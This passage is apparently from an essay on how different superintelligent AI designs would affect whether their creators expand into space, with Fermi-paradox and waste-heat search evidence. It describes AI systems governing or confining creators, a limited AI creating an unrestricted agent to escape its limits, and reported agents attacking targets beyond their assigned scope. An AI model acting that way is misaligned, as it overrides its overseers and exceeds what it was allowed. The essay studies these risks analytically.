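| Yes | No | Nobody leaves |
| No | Yes | The creators decide, and so may any AI they build later |
| No | No, but it cannot enforce this | The same, though the AI may refuse to help |

An AI with no interest in expanding into space halts its creators' expansion only if it governs them and forbids them to expand. *Would the need for control limit a superintelligent rational agent's expansion* starts from an AI that already governs, and says its argument can apply whether or not the creators succeed in making the AI friendly. But several different designs could count as friendly, and they lead to outcomes in different rows of the table.

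An AI that does not govern may not settle whether expansion happens, because creators who have built one AI can build another. If each new AI independently has a 10 per cent chance of wanting to expand, the chance that at least one of the first 22 does is about 90 per cent.

### An AI that obeys its creators

An obedient AI does what its creators tell it and lets them correct its goals or switch it off. The creators decide whether to expand into space, and the AI builds their ships or guards their borders as they wish. If the AI stopped obeying, the result could reverse, since it might ban departures or leave without its creators.

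Creators may also disagree about what to order an AI to do. A comment on *The Grabby Values Selection Thesis*, an online essay about which values will spread through space, describes a hypothetical case in which two groups share an obedient AI. One group wants to expand whatever the consequences, and the other only if expansion is safe. If the AI helps each group in proportion to its size, they race, and the less careful group probably wins. If the careful people join the other group's project to make it safer, they slow it down and gradually lose influence, until only those who no longer press hard for safety remain. Another commenter doubts that this pressure toward expansion is strong, because it needs many different groups competing for a long time. That commenter adds that the people now trying to control advanced AI seem only somewhat keener on expansion than average.

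The rule for settling disagreements could matter more than the size of the groups. Suppose ten groups share the AI and each independently has an even chance of wanting to launch self-replicating probes. The chance of a launch is 99.9 per cent (1 − 0.5¹⁰) if any one group can order it, but 0.1 per cent (0.5¹⁰) if any one group can veto it. Majority voting falls between the two, but over time it favours expansion, because voters can reopen a decision to stay but cannot recall probes that have already spread. If they vote once a century and each vote independently has a 5 per cent chance of approving a launch, the chance of at least one approval in 10,000 years (100 votes) is 99.4 per cent.

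An obedient AI might take orders from only a few people. According to Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), a small group that staged a coup could gain unprecedented control over a country by having obedient AIs run its government and economy. Such a group might ban departures to protect its own power, and its AI would enforce the ban even if it had no goals concerning space. Most of the creators would then be unable to leave, even though the AI worked as its designers intended. The group could still send its own ships, so a few of the creators, or their machines, might expand into space.

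A ban like this would end if the group changed its mind or lost control of the AI. It could become permanent if the last person with authority died and the AI kept enforcing the last order it received. Designers could prevent this by making every order expire unless someone renewed it.

### An AI that shares its creators' values

An AI could instead act on what its creators care about, without waiting for orders. If it governs, it decides on expansion itself, but it should reach the conclusion they would reach with better information and more time. That conclusion might differ from what they currently say they want. Creators who call for settlement might mainly want safety, which the AI could perhaps provide at home. Others might never have thought about space but care about knowledge or the number of happy lives, both of which settlement could greatly increase.

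This AI could settle many disagreements by dividing up territory. Those who love the home planet could keep it, and those who want to leave could have distant stars. This fails when one side cares about what happens everywhere. Suppose 1 per cent of the creators believe that settlement anywhere would cause intolerable suffering. Giving them their own planet would not meet their objection, so the AI would have to decide how much weight to give a small but passionate minority.

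A small mistake in what an AI learns about its creators' values could reverse the result. An AI that had learned how much people value safety, but not how much they value running their own lives, might confine them. It could also learn their values correctly but keep acting on them after those values had changed.

*The Grabby Values Selection Thesis* adds a reason to expect such a change, since the kind of selection Hanson modelled should make expansionist values more common within a civilisation. This process stops if someone fixes the civilisation's values early and permanently. A value-sharing AI that governed might do this, while an obedient AI would leave its creators' values free to change. If the founders preferred to stay at home, their descendants could still be there a million years later under the value-sharing AI, whereas under the obedient AI they could start expanding as soon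 as enough of them wanted to.

### An AI limited in task, time or region

Designers can also limit what an AI does, how long it works or where it acts. *Low-impact agency* (Naiff and Goel, 2023) discusses Yudkowsky's example of an AI that places two strawberries, identical down to the cellular level, on a plate and does nothing else. Only a very powerful AI could do this, but if the limit holds, it won't govern its creators or expand into space itself. The creators still decide whether to expand into space, and their next AI may help them do so.

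An AI whose goal has a time limit would have little reason to travel between stars. If the goal covers only the next 100 years, a probe at 1 per cent of light speed would travel one light-year before the deadline, less than a quarter of the distance to Proxima Centauri. But the AI would also have no reason to care whether its creators could leave afterwards, so it might use up the home system's most accessible materials to finish its work on time.

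A regional limit has to cover the AI's actions as well as its goals. As Bostrom pointed out, an AI that cares only about its home planet could still gather distant matter to protect or improve that planet.

Some limited tasks would require the AI to govern. For example, an AI ordered to make sure that nobody builds a dangerous AI for the next 100 years would have to stop or inspect every departing ship, because a ship could carry the means to build one beyond the first AI's reach. If the time limit worked, any ban on departures would delay expansion by only a century.

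The most serious failure would be for an AI to obey its limits but create another agent without them. Naiff and Goel describe research showing that this could defeat some rules meant to stop an AI from gaining power. The rules measure only what the AI itself can do, so they do not count the abilities of a second agent that it does not control. An AI barred from acting beyond Neptune could build an unrestricted AI and release it. The creators would then have a rival for other star systems, even though the original AI had never left their own.

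Present-day AI systems do not always stay within the scope they are given. In August 2026, OpenAI and the evaluation organisation METR published reports on a security test in which OpenAI's agents had broken into another company's systems. The UK's AI Security Institute reported in September that an OpenAI model, with some safeguards switched off, attacked targets outside its assignment in more than a quarter of simulated runs. Anthropic had disclosed breaches by its own models during misconfigured tests. These reports are weak evidence about a superintelligence, because the systems involved are far less capable and some of the failures depended on how people had set up the tests. A superintelligence might be much better at understanding the intended limits, or at getting round them.

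### An AI built to have little side effect

Instead of listing everything an AI must leave alone, designers could tell it to change the world as little as possible. Armstrong and Levinstein (2017), in *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences*, propose that the AI should maximise

U = u − μR.

Here u is how well the AI does its task, R is how much it changes the world, and μ sets how heavily that change counts. The score u has an upper limit that the AI can approach without much difficulty, so the AI cannot score high enough to justify enormous changes.

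The AI estimates R by comparing the world in which it exists with one in which nobody ever switched it on. Armstrong and Levinstein suggest describing each world by millions or billions of facts, such as the air pressure in Dhaka, the closing numbers of the Shanghai stock exchange and the rotation speed of Jupiter's moon Io. The AI would try to keep the probability of each combination of facts close to what it would have been without the AI. Taking over the world would almost certainly change some of these probabilities.

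Under this design the creators decide about expansion, because they would have decided about it in a world without the AI. However, the result depends heavily on the baseline, the state of the world that the AI uses for comparison. *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2018) tested three baselines on simple simulated tasks.

The first baseline was the world as it stood when the AI started. In one task, a conveyor belt carries sushi to a hungry person, and the AI can reach its goal just as quickly whether or not it touches the sushi. With this baseline, the AI took the sushi off the belt, because the person would otherwise have eaten it and made the starting state impossible to restore. A ruling AI with the same baseline would have a reason to stop every starship, even if nobody had told it anything about space.

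The second baseline was the world as it would have been if the AI had never acted. With this baseline, the AI left other people's sushi alone but tended to undo its own work. In another task, it earned a reward for lifting a vase off a belt before the vase fell and broke. Because the vase would have broken without the AI, it collected the reward and then put the vase back on the belt. An AI that built a starship with this baseline might launch the ship to complete its task and then destroy the ship.

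The third baseline was the world as it would have been if the AI had skipped only its latest action. This removed the reason to undo earlier work. It also missed delayed harm, so Krakovna and colleagues had the AI predict what would follow if it took the action and then did nothing more, and compare that with doing nothing from the start. Effects further in the future counted for less. If γ is the weight that each time step has compared with the one before, everything that happens after n steps has a combined weight of

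γⁿ.

The choice of the discount factor γ could determine whether the AI builds a starship. For the 420-year trip to Proxima Centauri, a γ of 0.99 per year would give everything after the ship's arrival a weight of only 1.5 per cent, so the AI might build the ship and almost ignore the possible settlement of the Galaxy. With γ at 0.999999, the weight would be 99.96 per cent, and the AI might refuse to build the ship.

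The AI must also allow for changes that its task requires. Krakovna and colleagues give the example of making an omelette, which requires breaking eggs. They weigh the penalty for irreversible changes against the reward for the task, so that the AI will break eggs for an omelette but will not break a vase to save a few seconds. This works when the intended effect is fairly small. But for an AI to accept a change as large as settling another star, which could lead to the settlement of the Galaxy, it would have to give side effects so little weight that it might also accept many smaller changes that nobody wanted.

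Armstrong and Levinstein propose a specific exception for the large effect the creators want. The creators would have to define where that effect ends. If the exception covered the voyage but not the colony's growth, the AI might deliver 1,000 settlers and then prevent their population from reaching 2,000. If it covered everything the settlers and their descendants ever did, the AI could bring about almost any change by persuading the settlers to make it.

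The outcome also depends on how the AI measures change. Naiff and Goel discuss an AI that calculates that its actions have slightly shifted the Earth, and that this will greatly alter the planets' orbits within a billion years. If impact depends on how much mass moves, killing everyone on Earth would be trivial by comparison. The same measure would assign little impact to a 10-kilogram probe and a great deal to a project to deflect asteroids. A measure that gave weight to what people care about would rank these projects differently, but designers would have to tell the AI something about human values, which the approach was partly meant to avoid. *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects* (2021) argues that current measures of change still need some notion of value to separate good effects from bad ones. Without one, an AI would penalize a thriving colony as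 much as a disaster of the same size.

Inaction can also be a poor baseline. Naiff and Goel mention a self-driving car entering a bend, where doing nothing means a crash. For an AI piloting a starship, doing nothing might mean carrying its passengers past their destination.

Better designs can remove some of these problems. In Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues' *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (2020), an AI earns a reward for keeping possible future tasks achievable. This reward alone could lead the AI to block other people's irreversible actions, such as a launch. The proposed fix is to exclude from the reward any task that would have become impossible anyway if the AI had followed a default policy, such as doing nothing. Krakovna and colleagues proved that this removes the incentive to interfere when every action has exactly one possible result. Actions in interstellar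 settlement can have many possible results, so the proof doesn't apply there, and a low-impact AI might still confine its creators by mistake.

### An AI told to protect people at any cost

An AI with an absolute duty to protect people would itself decide whether they could go into space. As with the First Law of Robotics, it would forbid any voyage more dangerous than staying at home. It would also have a strong reason to govern. An obedient, limited or low-impact AI can often do its job while others run the world, but a protective AI fails whenever someone it cannot stop does something dangerous. Because it could never be completely certain that everyone was safe, it would have reason to keep extending its control.

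The result reverses if home becomes more dangerous than space. If the Sun were about to make Earth uninhabitable, the same AI would put everyone on ships, including those who would rather stay and die. The AI might also let digital copies of its creators leave while keeping the originals at home, if it mistakenly believed that digital minds were not people.

### Rivals with different values

The AIs discussed so far have had no competitors. If a considerate AI had to compete with one that cared only about spreading, it might fall behind, and its creators might then lose their chance to settle other star systems. The researcher Carl Shulman argued in 2012 that being considerate would put an AI at only a tiny disadvantage. *The Grabby Values Selection Thesis* treats his argument as one of the better reasons to doubt that competition strongly favours the most expansionist values.

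Shulman imagined two neighbouring civilisations that begin to spread at about the same time. The Eudaimonians want to fill star systems with people who lead rich, happy lives, while the Locusts want only to spread as fast as possible. Both need probes that can build factories and more probes, so each probe must carry an advanced AI and huge amounts of technical and astronomical data. Instructions to create good lives later might increase that data by a billionth. Since engines, fuel and machinery would make up most of a probe's mass, the extra instructions might slow it by only a trillionth. At that rate, the Eudaimonians would be a hundredth of a light-year behind after the Locusts had travelled 10 billion light-years.

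The expansion of the universe limits how far anyone can go, so the race ends long before such a small difference matters. In a universe with endless room, the difference would eventually be decisive, because the Locusts would surround the Eudaimonians and take nearly everything beyond them. Until the race ended, the Eudaimonians would put as much into speed as the Locusts did. They would start creating happy lives only in places that had fallen too far behind the frontier to help extend it. This would take great patience, which Shulman thinks is easier to program into a probe than to find in a person. Error-correcting codes would keep the probes from losing the original plan.

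The argument about the weight of the instructions is convincing, but caution could delay the Eudaimonians far more than carrying the instructions does. At close to light speed, a hundredth of a light-year is a delay of about four days. If they spent a year checking that their plan would not cause suffering, the delay would be nearly 100 times as long.

Safety checks along the way would slow a fleet even more. Suppose that probes make hops of 20 light-years at 1 per cent of light speed and spend 500 years building at each stop. They would take 12.5 million years to cover 100,000 light-years, and a 100-year inspection at every stop would add another half a million years. A fleet with good goals could keep up with the Locusts, but it might fall behind if it also took precautions against goal drift.

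Some values might also rule out a step needed to develop the best technology. One commenter on *The Grabby Values Selection Thesis* imagines that the most advanced technology requires software that suffers. Civilisations that refused to create it would lose to those that did not care, or that accepted the suffering to claim resources first. This would matter much less if there were many routes to the same technology. Another commenter suggests that with good enough engines, even a mildly expansionist civilisation would travel at nearly the speed of light, so the most expansionist ones would be only slightly faster.

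### The first to exploit the solar system

Rivals from the same planet would probably compete within their own solar system before they competed for other stars. Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) lists races to seize resources beyond Earth among the challenges that could arise if AI drives a century of technological progress in a few years. Earth receives so little of the Sun's light that whoever collected most of the rest would have far more energy than everyone else.

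It is not clear that the first to start would stay ahead. In its analysis of whether one country could outgrow the rest of the world, Forethought considers an economy in which AI workers produce the wealth that pays for more AI workers, so that growth gets faster as the economy gets larger. If output starts at Y₀ and k sets the pace, output after time t is

Y = Y₀ / (1 − kY₀t).

If one economy starts twice as large as another, the formula gives it infinite output by the time the smaller one has doubled. Physical limits would prevent infinite output, but the larger economy's lead could become enormous before it reached them.

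Other countries might still catch up by copying the leader's technology. Forethought tentatively concludes that the country leading in AI could probably outgrow the rest of the world, but only through a determined effort to keep its technology from spreading. Taking resources in space could make the lead permanent. Once technology reached its limits, countries that had copied all its technology would still be poorer than a leader that owned most of the solar system.

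This would happen even if each country took resources only in proportion to its economy. Forethought leaves open whether a country with 60 per cent of world output could take more than 90 per cent of the solar system.

The value of a head start depends mainly on how fast industry in space can grow. If it doubles every five years, a rival that starts a year earlier will have about 15 per cent more industry. If it doubles every year, the rival will have twice as much, and if it doubles every month, 4,096 times as much. A latecomer could try to build solar collectors closer to the Sun and shade the leader's, but a leader with thousands of times more machinery could probably stop it.

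With fast enough growth, even a company could gain such a lead. Forethought estimates that the world's productive physical capital, such as factories and machines, is worth about $400 trillion. A company that started with $1 trillion of this capital and doubled it every month would have $512 trillion after nine months. Forethought expects slower growth immediately after AI matches human workers, but according to a later note, monthly doubling is more plausible after a further burst of progress in AI software. If a company did gain such a lead, an obedient AI could leave the decision about expansion to whoever ran the company.

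A leader might also try to keep rivals on the ground. Forethought's *Space Debris and Launch Denial* (2025) examines whether someone could do this by filling low Earth orbit with debris. A rocket crosses the region in about eight minutes, with a current risk of fatal collision of roughly one in two million. Even if that risk rose 500,000-fold, about 78 per cent of launches would get through. Stopping ordinary launches might take around a million tons of debris of the most damaging sizes, compared with the nearly 15,000 tons of human-made objects now in orbit. Better shielding would raise the amount needed, and that much material would be hard to launch in secret. A superintelligence that already controlled space would have simpler options, such as shooting rockets down.

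If the first to exploit the solar system gains a lasting lead, a restrained AI may do little for creators who have unrestrained rivals. Suppose one group has a low-impact AI and another has an AI that takes all the sunlight it can. The low-impact AI would let the rival continue, because the rival would have done the same if the low-impact AI had never existed. The low-impact AI's creators would be free to leave, but they would soon have little energy for the journey and perhaps nowhere to go. An obedient AI could compete if its creators ordered it to, and one that shared their values might compete without being asked. To keep space open for its creators, either AI would have to claim resources about as fast as the rival did, reach an agreement with it, or stop it by force.

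If leads fade because technology spreads quickly or industry in space grows slowly, a restrained AI can wait without losing much. Its creators could take decades to decide whether to expand into space and still find most of the solar system unclaimed.

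## What the absence of visible aliens shows

If ruling AIs kept their creators at home, the Galaxy would look much as it does now. The absence of visible aliens is therefore consistent with such restraint, but only if the restraint has worked every time, because a single exception could have filled the Galaxy with settlers or machines.

### One exception is enough

Suppose that N civilisations have arisen early enough and near enough to have reached us, and that something holds each of them back with probability r, independently of the others. The chance that none of them expands is

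rᴺ.

If N is 1,000 and r is 0.999, this comes to about 37 per cent. Even if restraint failed in only one case in 1,000, at least one civilisation would probably have expanded into space.

| Number of civilisations | Chance that none expands if r = 0.999 | Failure rate that gives an even chance of none expanding |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 90% | 1 in 145 |
| 1,000 | 37% | 1 in 1,440 |
| 10,000 | 0.005% | 1 in 14,400 |
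| 1 million | Less than 1 in 10⁴³⁴ | 1 in 1.4 million |

For the 50 million civilisations that Garrett's figures imply, restraint could fail no more than about once in 72 million times.

This is why Hart rejected explanations based on how aliens typically behave, a mistake that Wright and colleagues call the "monocultural fallacy". Their examples include claims that alien species do not wish to travel, wreck their climates or become absorbed in computer simulations. A ruling AI avoids part of the problem by replacing a civilisation's many factions, any of which might launch a probe, with a single decision-maker, so N counts civilisations rather than factions. But civilisations ruled by AIs could still differ from one another.

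### A reason common to all superintelligences

Defenders of the control argument can answer that the cases are not independent. If no designer can ever certify that a distant agent is loyal, that is as true around every other star as it is here, and every superintelligence might work it out. Let c be the chance that some such reason exists and binds them all. The chance that nobody expands becomes

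c + (1 − c)rᴺ.

With c at 10 per cent and r at 0.999, the chance for a million civilisations is still 10 per cent, and adding more civilisations doesn't change it.

The reason must apply to every civilisation, though. If it applied to only 99 per cent of a million civilisations, whether the other 10,000 expanded would still depend on r, and the chance that none of them did would be 0.005 per cent. The control argument's claims about light delay and loyalty could hold everywhere. But no law of physics guarantees its other two assumptions, that a ruling AI takes over in every civilisation before anyone leaves and that all those AIs care more about keeping what they have than about what they could gain.

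Popov's case against galactic empires has the same weakness. Rational AIs need not share values, and Ivliev suggests that rationality may even make their values differ more, so a few might still send backups into space.

The absence of visible aliens might also have a common cause unrelated to AI. If copying errors eventually disabled every fleet of self-replicating probes, as Kowald proposed, the Galaxy would be quiet whether or not any AI tried to limit expansion.

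### Loud and quiet civilisations

*If Loud Aliens Explain Human Earliness, Quiet Aliens Are Also Rare* (Hanson, Martin and colleagues, 2021) divides civilisations into two kinds. Loud ones expand fast, last long and visibly change the regions they control. Quiet ones lack at least one of these traits. A civilisation confined by its AI would be quiet, and so would one that spread only through small, dim probes.

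Their argument starts from a puzzle about timing. Before a planet can produce a civilisation, life on it may have to get through several hard steps, each of which would usually take much longer than the planet stays habitable. If there are n hard steps, the chance of completing them all within a time T is proportional to

Tⁿ.

If n is 6, a planet that stays habitable ten times as long has a million times the chance of producing a civilisation. About 95 per cent of stars last longer than the Sun, some roughly 2,000 times as long. Most civilisations should therefore appear in the distant future. Hanson and colleagues calculate that more than 99 per cent would appear after today, unless n is below 3 and no planet stays habitable for more than 50 billion years.

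Hanson and colleagues estimate n, the number of hard steps, from Earth's history. The steps should divide the roughly 5.4 billion years in which Earth is habitable into n + 1 intervals of equal average length. Life appeared about 0.4 billion years after Earth became habitable, which suggests 12.5 steps. Complex life has about 1.1 billion years left, which suggests 3.9. They use 6 as a cautious middle value.

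Humans seem to have appeared surprisingly early in the universe's history, and Hanson and colleagues suggest that loud civilisations may explain why. If they will soon fill the universe, other civilisations can arise only in regions they have not yet reached.

Hanson and colleagues also estimate how often loud civilisations appear and how fast they expand. For frequency, they treat today as a typical date for one to begin, since humanity might become loud within about ten million years. They estimate speed from the absence of visible loud civilisations. Slow ones would be visible across patches of sky much larger than the full Moon, while fast ones would arrive so soon after their light that few observers would see them coming. Speeds above half that of light are therefore more likely in the model. It implies that loud civilisations already control 40 to 50 per cent of the universe, and that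 our descendants could meet one in 200 million to two billion years.

Suppose that one in R quiet civilisations turns loud. In the model, the timing determines the number of loud civilisations, and the number of quiet ones is R times that. If n is 6 and civilisations expand at close to light speed, R must exceed 10,000 before we should expect even one other civilisation to have ever existed in our Galaxy. For us to expect one that is active now, R must exceed 10 million, even if each civilisation lasts a million years. If they expand at half the speed of light, the required values of R are four to eight times smaller.

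If AIs held back 999 of every 1,000 civilisations, R would be 1,000, and we should expect only about 0.1 other civilisations in the Galaxy's history. For the Galaxy to have produced 1,000 others, restraint would have to fail for only about one civilisation in ten million. An informal Twitter poll by one of the researchers gave a median R for humanity of about 2.5, or a 40 per cent chance of becoming loud. If that were typical of civilisations, the expected number of others in the Galaxy's history would be about 1/4,000.

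However, the model can't test whether AIs restrain everyone, because it assumes that some civilisations expand and that humans might. If a ruling AI always prevented expansion, today's date would not be evidence of when loud civilisations begin. Humanity's early arrival would then need another explanation, such as planets around small, long-lived stars being unable to support advanced life. The idea of hard steps has also met forceful criticism, according to *The Cosmological Hart-Tipler Conjecture* (Kipping, 2026), which builds a model without it.

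### Machines from other galaxies

Kipping, an astronomer at Columbia University, extends the arguments of Hart and Tipler from our Galaxy to the whole universe. The model has three inputs: the rate λ at which a galaxy launches machines that spread by themselves, their speed u, and the earliest date at which anyone could launch them. Once machines have transformed a galaxy, it produces no more observers. In a universe that did not expand, the share of galaxies transformed after a time T would be

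f = 1 − exp(−λT − (π/3)gλu³T⁴),

where g is the number of galaxies per unit of volume. The term λT covers launches from within a galaxy, and the longer term covers arrivals from elsewhere. Arrivals soon dominate, because the volume that each launch reaches grows with the cube of time while new launches keep adding to the total. Kipping's results use a fuller version that allows for the expansion of the universe.

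| Speed (share of light speed) | Earliest launch after the Big Bang | Launches needed to fill half the universe by today |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 7.3 billion years | 1 per 240,000 galaxies |
| 10% | 4.5 billion years | 1 per million galaxies |
| Almost 100% | 4.5 billion years | 1 per billion galaxies |

The later starting date is the age of the universe when the oldest known rocky planets formed, plus the time Earth took to produce humans. The earlier date assumes that some rocky planets formed almost at once. With either date, ten times as many launches would fill 99.9 per cent of the universe instead of half.

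This makes the universality problem much worse. If each galaxy had produced just one civilisation on average, and restraint had failed only once in a million times, machines travelling at a tenth of light speed could still have filled half the universe by now. Centauri Dreams' *The Intergalactic Fermi Problem* (2026) links the result to what the scientist and novelist David Brin called the exclusion principle in 1983. Whatever explains the silence has to rule out even a single launch among a vast number of civilisations.

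Our own existence is weaker evidence than it looks, because observers could arise only in the regions that the machines had not reached. Even in a universe that was 99.9 per cent full, everyone who looked around would find themselves in an untouched part. Kipping therefore also tries a rule called the self-indication assumption, which gives more weight to possible universes with more observers in them. If launches become more common in step with civilisations, the number of observers is proportional to

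λe^(−kλ),

where k depends on the speed and the time available. This is largest when machines have transformed about 63 per cent of galaxies. With fewer launches there would be fewer civilisations, and with more launches there would be less room for them.

If every civilisation were restrained, civilisations could be common without any of them sending out machines, and the same rule would favour that universe even more. Kipping finds that so many civilisations would conflict with our failure to detect any. But the conflict disappears if the AIs that keep civilisations at home also make them hard to detect. Kipping stresses that there is no settled theory of this kind of reasoning, so it would be a mistake to rely on it for either conclusion.

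### What searches for waste heat could have found

Any civilisation that uses energy must get rid of it as heat. If it surrounded a star with solar collectors (a Dyson sphere), the collectors would absorb visible light and glow in the infrared. A galaxy full of Dyson spheres would look unusually dim in visible light and bright in the infrared. Astronomers call a civilisation that uses most of its galaxy's starlight Type III, after a scale that Nikolai Kardashev proposed in 1964.

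In 2015 Wright and colleagues published a search, led by Roger Griffith, of about 100,000 galaxies observed by the infrared space telescope WISE. None converted more than 85 per cent of its starlight into heat, and only 50 were bright enough in the infrared that they could be converting more than 50 per cent. The search could not rule out much smaller percentages, because dust warmed by young stars glows at the same wavelengths.

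*WISE/CatWISE Constraints on Dysonian Waste-Heat Technosignatures in Nearby Galaxies* (Huang, Tao and Zhang, 2026) sets an upper limit on the waste heat of each of 19,617 nearby galaxies. Even with all of a galaxy's light in the relevant infrared bands counted as possible waste heat, the typical limit was only 1.7 to 2.9 per cent of the starlight of a galaxy like the Milky Way. If a share f of galaxies hosted large Type III civilisations, the chance of finding none among N galaxies would be (1 − f)ᴺ, which falls to 5 per cent when f is about 3/N. Finding none among 19,617 galaxies therefore implies, with 95 per cent confidence, that no more than about one nearby galaxy in 6,500 hosts such a civilisation.

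Olivia Curtis, Wright and colleagues object in a 2026 paper that this method can set an upper limit on waste heat but never detect it. The method also leaves out galaxies whose colours suggest an active black hole or a burst of star formation, so it might miss a Type III galaxy with the same colours. Huang and colleagues found that including those galaxies hardly changed their limits.

Curtis's team modelled 129 galaxies one by one, using their brightness in 24 bands from ultraviolet to mid-infrared. The wide range helps because Dyson spheres would dim a galaxy's starlight as well as add waste heat. The team tested the method on 1,419 simulated cases and could detect waste heat down to 4 or 5 per cent of the starlight in galaxies that form few new stars. The team could explain the light from all 129 real galaxies without Dyson spheres. For the typical galaxy with few new stars and no dominant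 black hole, the upper limit was below 0.3 per cent. But because the sample is small, up to 2.6 per cent of galaxies could still have collectors that capture a quarter of their light.

According to Curtis's team, Brian Lacki's 2016 search of about three million galaxies found none that were completely enclosed and extremely cold. *Artificial Broadcasts as Galactic Populations* (2025) concludes that at most about one in a million moderately large galaxies contains a radio beacon with the power of a whole galaxy. Natural radio emission hides much weaker beacons, so the limits on them largely disappear.

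None of these searches would detect quiet expansion. If Ivliev's probes settled a billion sites and used 10¹⁶ watts at each, a generous amount for a small machine, they would use 10²⁵ watts in total, about a trillionth of the Milky Way's starlight. The tightest limits from Curtis's team are about three billion times too weak to rule that out.

| What has happened | Heat from whole galaxies | Heat from single stars | Artefacts in the Solar System |
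|---|---|---|---|
| No other civilisation exists | None | None | None |
| AIs keep every civilisation at home | None | Visible if the AI uses most of its star's light | None |
| An AI or its creators fill a galaxy and use much of its starlight | Visible | Visible | Possible if the galaxy is ours |
| Only small, quiet probes spread | Too faint | Too faint | Possible |

Detecting waste heat would show that something from another world had expanded into space, but not whether an AI had spread alone or taken its creators along.

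Searches of single stars come closest to testing restraint, because a ruling AI that stayed home might still build a Dyson sphere around its own star. According to the 2015 paper, if Hart was wrong, the Milky Way could contain many such civilisations, each with its own star. The paper cites surveys of 545 stars within about 80 light-years that found no nearly complete Dyson spheres. But if 1,000 ruling AIs had each enclosed one star, there would be only one Dyson sphere for every 250 million stars in the Galaxy. Surveys of 545 stars would almost certainly miss them all, and would also miss any AI that needed only a little power.

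### Looking for small artefacts

Ivliev predicts that astronomers will find few or no Type III civilisations and considers small, inactive objects a better target. These could last a long time on the Moon or on asteroids, in stable orbits, and among the Trojans, asteroids that share a planet's path around the Sun. Ivliev suggests searching around nearby stars for unexpected light on a planet's night side, strange patterns of orbiting dust, or several small anomalies close together. Signals would probably be weak, brief and aimed at a particular receiver, and they might never repeat. An ecosystem whose chemistry natural processes could not easily produce might be a sign that someone had planted it.

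These predictions are hard to test. A dead 10-kilogram probe might be less than a metre across, and the Moon alone has 38 million square kilometres of surface to search. Ivliev concedes that quiet expansion could be hard to distinguish from no expansion, and that searches for artefacts remain underdeveloped. Careful surveys of the places where objects last longest would be a fairer test than surveys of distant galaxies. If such careful surveys found nothing, Ivliev would take it as support for the view that no civilisation able to send such probes ever arose within reach.

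Ivliev already prefers that view because it does not require perfect coordination or secrecy. The alternatives are that such civilisations expand very sparsely, that their probes are here but undetected, or that some universal rule, such as a ban by every ruling AI, forbids even quiet probes. But the lack of known artefacts is only weak evidence for any of these explanations while so few people have looked for them.

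### If nobody else is nearby

We may also see no aliens because none ever existed in our part of the universe. Ivliev reports that Anders Sandberg, Eric Drexler and Toby Ord argue that biologists know so little about how easily life and intelligence arise that humans could plausibly be alone, or nearly so, in the observable universe. The Fermi paradox seems much less puzzling when people account for the uncertainty in their estimates than when they multiply single best guesses and get a large number of civilisations.

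Suppose, for example, that the Galaxy has ten billion suitable planets, and that the chance of a civilisation arising on each is equally likely to be 10⁻⁵, 10⁻¹⁰, 10⁻¹⁵ or 10⁻²⁰. Averaged over these four possibilities, the expected number of civilisations is about 25,000, almost entirely because of the highest figure. Yet the chance that the Galaxy contains none besides ours is about 59 per cent.

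If there were never any other civilisations nearby, there were no other AIs either, and the silence says nothing about what AIs do. Someone who isn't sure can still learn a little from it. Suppose there is a 60 per cent chance that nobody else arose nearby and a 40 per cent chance that many civilisations did. Suppose also that there is a 10 per cent chance of some reason that stops every superintelligence from expanding, and that without it at least one of the many would have expanded visibly. The chance of an empty sky is then

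0.6 + 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.64.

An empty sky raises the chance that the common reason exists from 10 per cent to about 16 per cent (0.1/0.64), and the chance that nobody else is nearby from 60 per cent to about 94 per cent. It is slight evidence for universal restraint and much stronger evidence that nobody else is nearby.

The absence of visible aliens would be stronger evidence of a common reason if biologists learned that intelligent life arises easily. If the initial chance that nobody else arose nearby were 10 per cent instead of 60, the same empty sky would raise the chance of a common reason from 10 per cent to about 53 per cent. Such a discovery would be stronger evidence that AIs restrain expansion than another survey that found no waste heat.
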